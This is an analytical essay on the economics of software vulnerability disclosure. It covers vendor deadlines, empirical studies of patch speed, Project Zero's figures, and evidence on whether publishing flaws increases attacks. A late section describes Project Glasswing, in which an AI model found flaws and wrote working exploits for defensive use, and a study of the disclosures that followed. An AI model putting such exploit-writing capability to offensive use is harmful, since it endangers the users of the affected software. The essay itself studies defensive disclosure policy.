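The vendor misses the 30-day deadline because meeting it would cost more than the vendor's share of the losses from a month of attacks after publication. It meets the 60-day deadline because any further delay would save the vendor less on the fix than it would lose from the attacks. The 60-day deadline produces a fix as quickly as immediate publication does, but secrecy protects customers while they wait.

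The best deadline here is longer than zero but finite, which is the general result Arora and his colleagues are known for. They found that a vendor typically releases its fix later than would be best for society, and that whoever sets the deadline should shorten the protected period to make the vendor act sooner. Sometimes the vendor then releases the fix on the day the period ends. The theory doesn't determine whether a real deadline should be 30, 60 or 120 days, because that depends on the costs.

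It also shows how much the earlier break-even figure depends on the vendor's motives. That calculation assumed the vendor takes 90 days however close attackers are to finding the flaw. A vendor that bore a quarter of the losses from secret attacks would work faster if it expected attackers to find the flaw soon. With the costs above and equal daily harm, secrecy would then beat immediate publication at every value of r. The case for publishing at once is stronger when the vendor cares only about bad publicity, since secret attacks rarely cause any.

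Vendors can also have reasons for secrecy unrelated to attackers. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, Swire's follow-up paper, separates whether secrecy improves security from whether it helps a company compete. Keeping a trade secret may help sales even if publishing it would make customers safer, so a vendor's preference for secrecy is poor evidence that secrecy protects users.

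Arora and his colleagues then relaxed some of their assumptions. When they let the vendor choose the quality of its fix, they found that a longer protected period doesn't always lead to a better fix. This weakens a common argument for long embargoes, though a very short one could still lead to careless work. They also let some customers use a workaround, such as switching off the vulnerable feature. This gives the body setting the deadline more power over the vendor, so that body should publish sooner. But customers who can't use the workaround are then exposed for longer, and total harm can rise.

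A disclosure deadline works only if the vendor can respond to it. Anderson and his colleagues once gave a vendor nine months' notice before publishing a flaw, and the company spent the whole time arguing about which department was to blame. Anderson still thought that little might get done without the threat of publication.

### Customers who never install the fix

In the payroll example so far, every customer has installed the fix on the first day. Choi, Fershtman and Gandal (2010), in *Network Security*, studied what happens when some customers don't. In their model, a vendor discovers a flaw in software it has already sold. It can announce the flaw and release an update, or keep quiet. The update protects only those who install it, and the announcement helps attackers work out how to attack everyone else.

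Suppose that 30% of customers would never install the update that fixes a flaw, and that attackers have a 20% chance of finding the flaw without help. If the vendor keeps quiet, the expected number of victims is 20 in every hundred customers. If it announces the flaw and attackers use the announcement, the 30 in every hundred who don't install the update become victims. Announcing reduces the expected number of victims only if the share of customers who don't install the update is smaller than the chance that attackers would have found the flaw anyway.

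The total doesn't show that customers' interests conflict. Announcing the flaw makes the 70 who would install the update safer and puts the other 30 at greater risk. Someone who thinks users are responsible for updating their own software may want the announcement even though it produces more victims. Anyone who counts every victim equally will want to know why the 30 don't update. Some are careless, but others run machines they cannot safely stop.

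A law that forced vendors to announce every flaw could increase total harm in a market where many people never install updates. The same law would reduce harm if updates were installed automatically, as Ranum had hoped, because very few customers would then remain exposed after an announcement.

A flaw can also affect products from several vendors. Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2007), in *Efficiency of Vulnerability Disclosure Mechanisms to Disseminate Vulnerability Knowledge*, found that there may then be no good deadline that gets every vendor to release a fix. If there is one, it falls between the deadlines that would be best for each vendor alone. A coordinator therefore shouldn't automatically wait for the slowest vendor, because customers of the faster ones would benefit from an earlier deadline.

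They also examined early warnings, in which a coordinator tells selected users about a flaw before there is a fix. They found that this doesn't necessarily reduce total harm, although the selected users can protect themselves. In the payroll example, the vendor might have less reason to hurry if its largest customers had already switched off the vulnerable feature, so small customers would wait longer for the fix.

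### The effect on later flaws

Each of these comparisons covers a single flaw. But publishing that flaw may also change how the vendor treats the next one, which can reverse the result.

In the earlier case, secret attacks do a tenth of the daily harm of public ones, and attackers need 150 days on average to find the flaw. Secrecy then does the payroll customers as much harm as about 2 days of public attacks, while immediate publication does as much as 60 days. Publication could still reduce harm in the long run if it led the vendor to fix later, privately reported flaws in 60 days instead of 90. That would reduce the harm from each of those flaws by the equivalent of 1.2 days of public attacks, so it would take about fifty of them to make up for the harm of the first publication.

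Fifty later flaws is a lot for one payroll program, though perhaps not for an operating system. If secret attacks are as harmful as public ones, the initial loss is about 38 days and each later flaw saves about 12, so four later flaws are enough to make up for it. Other vendors might also notice what happened and speed up their fixes, which would benefit people who never used the payroll program.

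Preventing flaws would help users more than fixing them faster. If the vendor responds by checking its code more carefully, each flaw it avoids saves the equivalent of more than 2 days, even when secret attacks do only a tenth of the harm. About 26 avoided flaws would then offset the harm from the original publication.

A credible deadline could produce much of this benefit with less harm to customers. The vendor has to believe that the researcher will publish if it does nothing, but she doesn't always have to publish before there is a fix. Schneier's claim that private reports work only because of the threat of full disclosure fits this model well. The threat may be very valuable even if carrying it out always harms the vendor's customers.

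A vendor may try to silence researchers instead of fixing its products. In February 2003, Anderson recalls, Citibank obtained an injunction against reports of cash-machine flaws that he and two colleagues had disclosed as expert witnesses in a trial. The three researchers published their attacks in the days before the hearing, and people downloaded the technical report more than 110,000 times. The bank's attempt at secrecy gave the flaws far more publicity, but less determined researchers might have kept quiet. If legal threats become a common response, publishing one flaw could make it harder to report the next, and later customers would no longer benefit.

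### What has to be measured

Applying these models requires data, and modest changes in the assumptions can change the best policy. The table lists the quantities that matter most and the payroll example's assumptions about them.

| Quantity | Assumed in the example | Effect on the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Time attackers need to find the flaw themselves | 150 days on average in the deadline table | The shorter it is, the less secrecy protects customers |
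| Time to fix | 90 days if secret, 60 if published or under a 60-day deadline | A larger difference favours publication or a deadline |
| Time from publication to the first attacks | None | A delay of ten days would cut the cost of immediate publication from 60 days to 50 |
| Daily harm from secret attacks, compared with public ones | Equal, or a tenth | Below two thirds, immediate publication can't win for this flaw alone |
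| Customers who can use a workaround | None, or half | More of them make early publication less costly |
| Customers who install the fix, and how soon | All, on the first day | Slow installation means that attacks continue after the fix |
| Vendor's treatment of later flaws | Fixes them 30 days sooner after a publication | A lasting improvement can repay the harm from one publication |

The effect on later flaws is especially hard to isolate, because a vendor that patches flaws faster after an embarrassing publication might have become faster anyway. Researchers would need to compare it with similar vendors that had not been embarrassed in this way.

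## Does publication make vendors fix flaws sooner?

The payroll example assumed that the vendor would take 90 days to fix a secret flaw and 60 days to fix a published one. The best-known attempt to measure the real difference is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010). It estimated that publication makes a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix on any given day. An earlier version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), estimated that immediate publication brings a fix almost 29 days sooner.

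These estimates are about vendors in the early 2000s. They also come from comparing flaws that somebody chose to publish early with flaws that stayed private, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

### How the study measured speed

Arora and his co-authors combined records from CERT/CC with others from SecurityFocus, the company that ran the Bugtraq list, so their data covered both private reports and early publication. They defined disclosure as publishing information about a flaw before the vendor has issued a fix. This is broader than full disclosure, because a notice with few technical details also counts. If a vendor announces a flaw and its fix on the same day, the flaw counts as undisclosed until then.

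They measured speed with a hazard rate, which is the chance that a vendor releases a fix for an unfixed flaw on a given day. If vendors fix two of 100 unfixed flaws in a day, the hazard rate is 2% a day. If it stays at 2%, a flaw waits 50 days for its fix on average, and about 55 of the 100 are still unfixed after 30 days.

The 2006 version reported that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, or 2.37 times as likely. In the example, this would raise the hazard rate from 2% to 4.74%, cut the average wait by 29 days to 21, and leave 23 flaws unfixed after 30 days. The 29-day reduction is close to the one in the paper, though real hazard rates need not stay constant. The 137% describes how fast vendors fix flaws, not how many they ever fix. In the example, vendors would eventually fix every flaw at either rate.

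Statisticians call this kind of analysis a survival model because medical researchers use it to study how long patients live. It has two advantages over comparing average times to fix. It can include flaws that are still unfixed when the study ends, recorded as lasting at least until then. It can also count a flaw that was secret for 30 days and then public for 10 as secret for the first period and public for the second.

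Arora and his co-authors also found that open-source vendors fixed flaws faster than closed-source ones, and that vendors fixed severe flaws sooner. Either effect could easily be confused with the effect of publication.

### Which flaws get published before a fix

Finders don't choose at random which flaws to publish early, which biases a simple comparison of fix times between those flaws and others. A researcher may publish because the vendor has ignored her for months. Slow vendors are then over-represented among the published flaws, and the comparison understates how much publication helps. It overstates the effect if researchers publish because attackers are already using the flaw, since the vendor would have hurried anyway, or if they mostly publish flaws that are simple to explain, since those may also be simple to fix.

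The timing of publication alone can create a false difference in fix times between published and private flaws. Suppose vendors fix 60 easy flaws in 10 days each and 40 hard ones in 60 days each, whether or not anyone publishes them. Finders wait 30 days and then publish any flaw that has no fix. Only the hard flaws become public, so published flaws take 60 days to fix and private ones take 10, even though publication had no effect. A survival model can reduce this error by counting the first 30 days of each hard flaw as private, but only hard flaws remain in the data after that.

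CERT/CC's involvement raises a similar problem. Arora and colleagues found that vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not disclosed. In their 2006 version, they suggested this was because CERT/CC had better lines of communication with vendors and provided useful analysis of each flaw. That is plausible, but CERT/CC may also have focused on flaws that vendors would have treated as urgent anyway. A statistical model can adjust for whether CERT/CC handled a flaw and how severe it was. Adjusting for how difficult the flaw was to repair is much harder because databases rarely record that.

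### A second look at the data

The researchers released data from the project, and *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code, plotted the share of flaws still unfixed after a given number of days. The curve for published flaws is higher than the curve for flaws that only the vendor knew about. Published flaws therefore went unfixed for longer, which is the opposite of what supporters of publication would expect.

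The blogger suspected that finders reported the most dangerous flaws privately and that vendors fixed those first. To check, he fitted a Cox model, a common survival model, that adjusted for severity, year, vendor size and whether the code was open source. He concluded that privately reported flaws took 35% longer to fix than published ones, and a revised model raised this to 63%. If so, severity would explain the plot, and the popular belief that publication speeds up fixes would be right.

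However, the blogger seems to have read his results backwards. In a Cox model of time to fix, a ratio above 1 normally means a faster fix. His average ratio for private flaws was about 1.35, so vendors fixed private flaws faster even after the adjustment. His other results support the usual reading. The ratios for open-source vendors (1.24) and for severity were also above 1, which would mean that open-source vendors were faster and that severe flaws were fixed sooner, as Arora and his co-authors had found. The blogger's reading would imply the opposite in both cases.

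The factors he adjusted for therefore don't explain the gap on average, but the gap reversed between 2001 and 2003. For a flaw of average severity, his coefficients imply that the hazard rate for private flaws was about 2.8 times the rate for published ones in 2001, 1.4 times in 2002 and 0.7 times in 2003. Vendors may have changed that much in two years, but it seems at least as likely that a different sort of flaw was getting into the database.

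The model is also weak evidence either way. Shape of Code called its quality very poor, and the model accounted for only about 15% of the variation. The printed formula includes each record's length but not its starting date, so it is unclear how the model treated a flaw that was private for a month and then became public.

Arora and colleagues reported that a second public data set gave results consistent with their main ones. Shape of Code may have used this second set, since it described its data as coming from the US National Vulnerability Database for 2001 to 2003. The original study was more careful, and the direction of the effect it found is probably right. But the reanalysis is a reason to doubt the exact figure of two and a half times, because a different model of closely related data gave a different answer in two years out of three.

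### Competitors, laws and shareholders

Pressure to fix a flaw quickly can come from rival vendors and customers as well as from the finder. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2005), in *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release*, studied flaws that affected several vendors at once. When one vendor releases a fix, it reveals the flaw to anyone attacking the others' products. The researchers called this the disclosure threat and estimated that it brought fixes forward by about 24 days. Customers can also compare vendors and punish the slow ones, and this competition brought fixes forward by 52 days on average. Vendors with larger sales also released fixes sooner, by about 2.5 days for each additional 10% in sales.

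If these estimates are right, worry about losing customers speeds vendors up about twice as much as worry that a rival's fix will reveal the flaw. But shared code could explain part of both effects. Vendors often have the same flaw because they use the same code, and once someone has repaired that code, the others can copy the repair and release their fixes sooner, even if neither worry affected them.

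Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012), in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*, also used a survival model, with data from the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's computer emergency team and vendors' websites. They found that vendors were quicker to fix flaws that let an attacker read or alter data than flaws that only let an attacker take a service offline. A single severity score can hide that difference, so two flaws with the same score may not be a fair comparison. Vendors also reacted faster under pressure from legislation, which suggests that publication is only one way to push vendors to act sooner.

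*An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price* (Telang and Wattal, 2007) found that a vendor lost about 0.6% of its market value on average when a flaw in its products was announced, and more if no fix was available. A vendor that cares about its share price therefore has a reason to release a fix before the announcement. The study measured investors' reactions, though, and managers may care more or less than shareholders about a fall of that size.

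### The threat to publish

A vendor may release a fix on day 85 because the finder has promised to publish on day 90. A study that compares flaws published before a fix with flaws kept private until then would count this one as private. The more effective such threats are, the faster vendors appear to fix privately reported flaws, and the less difference publication appears to make.

CERT/CC had said in 2000 that it would start disclosing flaws, so many vendors who received private reports could expect publication eventually. This probably affected the original study, which compares early publication with private reports that might later be made public. The study gives little idea of how vendors would behave if no finder ever went public.

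The most detailed evidence about the threat of publication comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, including Google's own. Vendors have 90 days to release a fix before the team publishes the details. For more than a decade before that, Google's researchers had let vendors choose the publication date. Project Zero (2019) recalls that many fixes then took over six months and that some never came. Between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws by the deadline and another 238 within a 14-day grace period.

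The contrast is striking, but it rests on the team's memory of the earlier period, and there is no count of the old reports to compare with the new ones. Other things also changed during the decade. Vendors hired security staff, and customers became more used to frequent updates.

In its one comparison that keeps more things constant, the team found that a vendor responded 40% faster over seven years of reports about the same product. Another vendor doubled the frequency of its security updates in response to the policy. These are probably the best examples of the threat of publication working, but the team does not name the vendors and may have picked the two that improved most.

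Google (2015) reported that vendors had fixed 85% of 154 flaws within 90 days, and 95% of the 73 flaws both filed and fixed since the start of October 2014. The higher figure is weak evidence that the deadline was working better, because it leaves out flaws that were still open in February 2015, and any flaw filed in December could not yet have missed the deadline. Over the next ten years, the share fixed within 90 days was again about 85%.

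### Project Zero's fix times

The table shows how long vendors took to fix the flaws that the team reported in each of five years. Schoen (2022), writing for Project Zero, published the first three rows. The other two are averages calculated from the team's public lists of individual flaws. The 2025 row includes only flaws reported from June onward.

| Year of report | Fixed flaws | Average days to fix |
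|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 199 | 67 |
| 2020 | 87 | 54 |
| 2021 | 63 | 52 |
| 2025 | 37 | 81 |
| 2026, up to 3 November | 57 | 48 |

The average time to fix a flaw fell by 15 days between 2019 and 2021, but the deadline was 90 days throughout, so introducing it cannot explain the fall. Schoen suspected that vendors had become used to deadlines and had learned from one another. He also warned that the samples were small and that a change in what the team chose to study could affect the average as much as a change in how vendors behaved.

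His figures for separate vendors support this warning. The different mix of products in 2021 would have cut the overall average by about 3 days even if every group of vendors had kept its 2019 average. About 8 more days of the 15-day fall come from a mixed group of other vendors, for which there were only 14 flaws in 2021. Apple, Microsoft, Google and Linux together account for only about 4 days, and Google's average rose slightly.

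By 2025 all of the vendors' apparent progress had disappeared. Project Zero lists three flaws in BigWave, a video component of Google's Pixel phones, that took about 200 days each to fix. Even without these, the average is 70 days. The threat of publication had not weakened, since the team had begun announcing within a week that it had reported a flaw, without giving the details. The longer times may reflect harder flaws or different products, and the shorter times in 2021 may reflect easier flaws or different products too.

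The much lower average for 2026 is biased toward quick fixes, because flaws that take longer to fix are not in it yet. On 3 November, when Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* was last updated, vendors had not fixed 50 of the flaws reported that year. A fairer measure uses only the 46 flaws reported at least 90 days earlier. Vendors had fixed 40 of them, in about 50 days on average. Including the other six, counted by how long they had been open on that date, brings the average to 68 days, and it will rise until vendors fix them.

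Neither Schoen's account nor the newer lists can show how much difference the threat of publication makes, because every flaw in them came with that threat. They include no similar flaws that the team reported to the same vendors without a deadline. Schoen also thought vendors might handle the team's reports unusually quickly, both because publication was a real risk and because they trusted the reports. A vendor might well respond quickly to a clear, reliable report even if its author never meant to publish.

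An experiment could separate these effects. The team could write all its reports in the same way and attach the deadline to a random half. Vendors would have to believe that the team would keep the other half secret, and the team would find it hard to convince them after more than ten years of publishing. If the team is right about deadlines, it would also have to accept slower fixes for that half.

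### Fixes that arrive near the deadline

Some of the timing looks like a response to the threat of publication. Microsoft took between 75 and 103 days to fix each of the twelve Windows flaws in the 2025 list, close to the 90-day limit and within the 104 days that the grace period allows. Arora, Telang and Xu's model predicts this kind of bunching. But Microsoft also releases fixes in batches, so several flaws can share a release date and the twelve are not really separate decisions.

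If the deadline caused the bunching, it could have sped up some fixes and delayed others. Some might have taken six months without it. Microsoft might have been able to finish others in three weeks but put them off because it had 90 days. The 2026 list includes two Windows flaws that it fixed in 8 and 19 days.

A deadline may affect when a vendor releases a fix more than how fast its programmers write one. Schoen could time the two stages separately for web browsers because their source code is public. For Google's Chrome, the corrected code appeared about 5 days after the report, and the release followed 25 days later. For WebKit, the software behind Apple's Safari, the correction took 12 days and the release another 61. Most of the delay was in testing, packaging and waiting for the next update, and a vendor can shorten the wait by releasing updates more often.

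How soon vendors release a fix after missing a deadline is closer to a test of publication itself. Google wrote in 2015 that vendors who missed a deadline usually released the fix very soon afterwards. This may show that publication made them hurry, or only that the fix was almost ready. But two flaws in Google's Pixel phones, which the team had reported on 17 March 2026, still had no fix on 3 November, 141 days after the deadline. Five of the six overdue flaws on the list were in Android or Pixel, so the threat of publication by its own team did not always get Google to fix flaws on time.

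### Who waits longer

Even if deadlines speed up fixes for the flaws Project Zero reports, they may delay fixes for others. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors have prioritized its reports over those without deadlines. It expects this to improve as more researchers set deadlines, because vendors would then have to prioritize flaws by severity.

Vendors made the same complaint when the team consulted them about cutting the deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports that they said a harsh deadline could make them fix the flaws the team had found before more severe ones. They had an interest in keeping the longer deadline, but the problem they describe is real for any vendor with too few programmers. It could also affect the results for early publication, since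 a vendor may move staff from an unpublished flaw to a published one.

Suppose a vendor can work on only one flaw at a time and each fix takes 30 days. It plans to fix a severe flaw first and a milder one second, but someone publishes the milder flaw, so the vendor reverses the order. The published flaw is now fixed on day 30 instead of day 60. A study that tracked only that flaw would find that publication sped up the fix by 30 days, but would miss that customers waited 30 days longer for the severe flaw to be fixed.

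## Does publication lead to more attacks?

Attackers tend to use a flaw more once its details are public. Studies from the 2000s and 2010s mostly support this, but their estimates of the increase differ. One of the largest studies found that full disclosure made attacks happen sooner but did not increase their total number.

Publication could in principle reduce attacks, because it informs users as well as attackers. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, set out the two effects in a model. In simplified form, the number of attacks on a flaw each day is

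N × m × s × κ

where N is the number of attackers, m is the share of them who know about the flaw, s is the share of those who think an attack is worth the cost, and κ is the most attacks that one attacker can launch in a day. Publication raises m. It can also lower s, since users who protect themselves leave attackers fewer machines to break into.

Suppose there are 1,000 attackers and each can launch 10 attacks a day. While the flaw is secret, 1% of them know about it and half of those think it worth using, so there are 50 attacks a day. If publication raises the share who know to 20%, attacks will increase unless the share of those attackers who think the flaw worth using falls to 2.5% or less. Users would have to react very quickly to bring it that low.

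### Fourteen decoy computers

Arora and his colleagues looked for the effect in recordings from 14 honeypots, made during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. A honeypot is a decoy computer that does no real work, so nearly everything it receives from the internet is an attack or a probe. They picked 328 vulnerabilities at random from a public database and searched the recordings for attacks on each one, using signatures, which are rules for recognising the traffic of a known attack. They classed each vulnerability in each period as secret, published without a patch, or patched. Only 44 of the 328 vulnerabilities attracted any attacks.

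The paper's simplest comparison suggests that publishing a flaw adds 0.74 attacks per machine per day and that patching a published flaw removes 0.48. Both figures appear to contain an arithmetic mistake. The method adds up the changes in each group of flaws' average daily attacks from one period to the next. Between the third and fourth periods, the average for published flaws fell from 2.24 attacks a day to 0.28, but the paper counts this as a rise of 1.96. With that error and some smaller ones corrected, publication adds about 0.27 attacks a day and patching makes almost no difference.

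Even the 0.27 depends on one figure from the first period, when secret flaws attracted an average of 2.38 attacks a day, with a standard error of 2.22. In the other eight periods, they never attracted more than 0.30 a day. Leaving out the first period makes the estimated effect of publication slightly negative.

A regression that compares each flaw with itself over time is better evidence. In that regression, attacks per day were higher by 0.11 after publication, and by a further 0.17 once there was a patch. Opponents of publication would expect an increase, but the 0.11 is the difference between two estimates with standard errors of 0.14 and 0.09, so the true effect of publication may well be zero.

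The researchers also fitted a model in which attacks could rise or fall with the time since publication. Attacks jumped when a flaw became public and then declined slowly. *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2004) had reported a similar pattern. The pattern is believable, but the model's predictions are implausibly high. It predicts about 35 attacks a day on each machine almost a year after a flaw's publication, when the average for published flaws in the data was 0.45.

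Some attacks came before publication. The researchers saw attacks on a flaw during one of the periods in 153 cases. In 37 of these, the flaw was still secret and would not be published for another 253 days on average. This supports the claim that attackers already know about some of the flaws that researchers find, but the database included only flaws that eventually became public.

Honeypots also give a partial view of attackers, because they attract people who try addresses at random but miss a spy who has chosen one company. They count attempts, so the study doesn't show how many real machines attackers broke into.

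### Zero-days before and after they become public

Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, studied real computers instead. Both worked at Symantec and had data from 11 million machines that used its anti-virus software. They began with flaws that were already public and looked up which viruses exploited each one. They then took the digital fingerprints of those viruses' files and searched for them in a history of the programs users had downloaded. If a malicious file appeared in the history before anyone disclosed the flaw it exploited, they had found a zero-day attack.

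The download history included files not yet known to be malicious, so this method could find attacks that nobody had noticed at the time. It found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, between 2008 and 2011, including 11 that nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before the flaw became public, with a range of 19 days to 30 months. Most reached only a few machines.

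After disclosure, attacks on these flaws rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000. The number of different malicious files that exploited them rose by a factor of 183 to 85,000, which suggests that many more people were writing or adapting the attacks.

In the payroll example, secrecy did less harm for a single flaw whenever a day of secret attacks did less than two thirds as much damage as a day of public ones. If damage were proportional to the number of attacks, even the smallest increase that Bilge and Dumitras found, a doubling, would meet that condition, because a day of secret attacks would do half as much damage. With a hundredfold increase, 312 days of secret attacks would do about as much damage as three days of public ones.

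But damage probably isn't proportional to the number of attacks. People use zero-days mainly against chosen targets. One of the best-known cases of the period was Stuxnet, a worm that used four zero-days to attack industrial control systems. A few attacks like that may matter more than thousands of infected home computers, although the owners of those computers would still prefer that the flaw had stayed secret.

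The study has no comparison group, since all 18 flaws became public. Some attacks might have spread even without publication, as the first attackers sold their methods or became less careful. The flaws are also unusual because attackers had already found each of them worth using, whereas attackers ignored most of the flaws in the honeypot study.

The 18 flaws also don't show the effect of full disclosure. Bilge and Dumitras counted any public announcement as disclosure, including a vendor's own notice, and vendors often release a patch on the same day or soon afterwards. An increase in attacks after such a notice is an effect of publishing the flaw at all, which coordinated disclosure delays but doesn't prevent.

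### Earlier and wider, with the same total

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compares attacks on flaws that finders published at once (full disclosure) with attacks on flaws that finders first reported privately to vendors or security companies. Mitra and Ransbotham call the private route limited disclosure, but most people now call it coordinated disclosure. Some security companies also buy flaws from finders so that they can write filters to block the attacks. Mitra and Ransbotham had studied these markets with Jon Ramsey in *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?* (2012).

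Their data consisted of 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. These systems watch a firm's network traffic and raise an alert when something matches the signature of an attack. The researchers found that full disclosure made a first attack more likely, sped up the spread of attacks from firm to firm, and increased the share of firms attacked. The total number of attacks stayed about the same.

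The finding about speed looks fairly solid, because it also appears in two earlier versions of the work. The finding about the total number of attacks is a little less stable. *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2013) reported that immediate publication slightly reduced the number of attacks and only slightly increased the share of firms they reached.

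The total number of attacks can stay the same even as they reach more firms, if each firm receives fewer of them. The table shows an invented case in which every attack has a 5% chance of success.

| | Coordinated disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Firms attacked | 100 | 125 |
| Attacks on each firm | 100 | 80 |
| Total attacks | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| First and last attack | Days 30 and 130 | Days 5 and 85 |
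| Firms broken into | 99 | 123 |

With 80 attempts, an attacker gets into an unprotected firm about 98% of the time, so the other 20 attempts add almost nothing. Spreading the same attacks over more firms produces 24 more victims. For most victims, then, the number of firms attackers reach matters more than the number of attacks they make. The total number of attacks still matters to the staff who handle the alerts and to anyone whose service fails under heavy traffic.

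The timing of an attack matters to a firm only relative to when the firm protects itself. An attack on day 5 is worse than one on day 30 if the firm would have installed a fix on day 20. But if full disclosure also prompts the firm to switch off the vulnerable feature on day 3, the attack on day 5 fails too.

In a summary for LSE Business Review, Mitra and Ransbotham pointed out that attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner. They reasoned that attackers give up on a method when it stops working, so firms must have protected themselves earlier. For this reason, they did not conclude that coordinated disclosure was better.

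Attacks may also have ended early because others had already broken into the vulnerable machines. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang had noted when they set out their model that attackers lose interest when this happens. The count of new attacks would look much the same whether the machines had been protected or already compromised. To tell the two apart, the researchers would need to know which firms attackers had broken into, and an alert doesn't show that.

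Finders choose which flaws to publish, which is a problem here as it was for the studies of vendors' speed. They may be more tempted to publish at once when a flaw is easy to demonstrate. Such a flaw is probably also easy to exploit, and would attract early attacks under any disclosure policy.

Full disclosure had a larger effect on attacks when people were reporting many vulnerabilities. Mitra and Ransbotham suggested that attackers may deliberately choose busy periods, when security staff have too much to deal with. The same pattern could also occur without any planning by attackers, because overworked staff respond more slowly and attacks then spread further. If either explanation is right, full disclosure would be more dangerous in a year with a very large number of newly reported flaws, such as 2026.

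### More flaws published after Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with twelve launch partners, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Anthropic itself. The partners received Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws in programs and write working exploits with little human help. They were to use it defensively, on their own and open-source software. IBM joined in May, and on 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations. Chinese and Russian companies could not take part, because Anthropic's terms already barred them from its models.

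If publishing flaws causes attacks, a sudden increase in published flaws should be followed by more attacks. Mosk compared the 13 named Glasswing firms with 267 Chinese firms between October 2025 and September 2026. The number of flaws the Glasswing firms disclosed rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 more per firm each month. It rose by only about 40% relative to 26 large firms outside China, but that comparison stopped in May because some of the 26 may have gained access in June. Much of the growth relative to the Chinese firms came after May, so the different periods explain part of the gap between the two figures.

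The number of flaws that attackers exploited did not change noticeably. Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months of publication. Mosk made this comparison with the 26 firms outside China because the records contained only eight attacks on Chinese products within three months, which was too few.

The share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited probably fell because the firms found more flaws that no attacker was using. Suppose attackers exploit 7 of the 350 flaws that a group of firms discloses in a month, or 2%. If a new tool helps the firms find another 350 flaws that no attacker was using, the share falls to 1% even though attackers still exploit 7. The share of zero-days falls for the same reason. Companies often discover a zero-day because they notice someone using it, whereas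 a model that scans code will mostly find flaws that nobody is using yet.

Mosk warns that with only 13 firms in the treated group, the usual statistical methods may make the estimates look more precise than they are, and he calls the fall in the share suggestive. In his view, the counts show that attacks on the Glasswing firms did not double, but they are too imprecise to exclude a smaller rise or fall.

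In his estimates, the 95% range for the change in the number of flaws exploited within three months of publication runs from a fall of about 68% to a rise of about 38%. If attackers had used the additional flaws as often as the earlier ones, the number exploited should have risen at least as fast as disclosures, by 40% or more, which the result only just rules out. For flaws exploited within one month, the range extends to a rise of about 160%, so the result rules out much less.

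The most relevant flaws are those that attackers started using only after publication, because publication cannot have caused attacks that began before it. For those flaws, the range runs from a fall of almost 80% to nearly a tripling. Of the Glasswing flaws disclosed since the launch, Mosk found only five that attackers first exploited within 90 days after disclosure, which is too few to show whether publication caused more attacks.

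Three months may also be too short. Reported intrusions through phf, the 1990s web server program, did not climb steeply until six months after the correction. Mosk's measure would miss an attack that began that late on a flaw disclosed in April 2026.

If the true change is close to zero, the reason may be that, as Mosk suggests, attackers have limited capacity and choose the flaws that offer the best return. A gang with enough staff to use six flaws a month will use six whether it can choose from 350 or 700. Limited capacity would also explain why Mitra and Ransbotham found the same total number of attacks under both policies. The additional flaws did not look harmless, since a public scoring system that predicts exploitation rated them about as dangerous as earlier ones, and the number with public exploit code rose roughly in line with disclosures.

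Glasswing did not change how people published flaws. The firms' own security teams accounted for about a third of the increase, and outsiders reported more flaws too. Vendors normally publish flaws from both sources together with a fix. The study has no comparison group of similar flaws published without a fix, so it can't show what would have happened if the finders had published everything immediately.

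The project may also have affected firms outside it. After the launch, outside researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other vendors outside China. Attackers can read about those flaws too. If some of the new attacks were on the comparison firms, the Glasswing firms would look safer than they were.

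### Attacks that nobody notices

All of these studies count only detected attacks, and publication makes attacks easier to detect. Security companies use the published details of a flaw to write signatures for attacks that exploit it. Before publication they usually have nothing to look for, so recorded attacks may rise partly because a larger share of them is detected.

Suppose attackers use a flaw 100 times a day, both before and after it becomes public. Security software recognises 2% of the attacks beforehand and 60% afterwards. Recorded attacks rise from 2 a day to 60, a thirtyfold increase, although the actual number of attacks hasn't changed.

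This bias could easily explain the smallest increase that Bilge and Dumitras found, a doubling, but it is a poor explanation for the largest, a 100,000-fold rise. If the number of attacks had not changed, detection before disclosure would have had to miss at least 99,999 of every 100,000. Their method also reduces the bias, because they could use a new fingerprint to find old attacks in the download history. It still misses any attack whose files were never identified as malicious, so an attacker who made a new file for each victim and stopped before disclosure might not appear in the data.

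In the honeypot study, the researchers could also recognise attacks from before a flaw's publication, because they kept the raw traffic and searched it with signatures from public collections. But some signatures depend partly on which service a message is addressed to, and a signature that broad might wrongly match an attack on an old flaw in the same program as the secret one. The researchers recorded one apparent attack on a secret flaw 453 days before the flaw's publication, which could be a real zero-day attack or a false match of this kind.

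The alerts at 960 firms could be biased in either direction. A finder who uses coordinated disclosure may tell security companies in advance, so they can have a signature ready on the day of publication. After full disclosure, they start work at the same time as the attackers, and their systems may miss the first attacks. Full disclosure would then speed up attacks even more than the study found. But if full disclosure gives the companies more detail, their signatures may catch more of the later attacks, which would make full disclosure look worse than it is.

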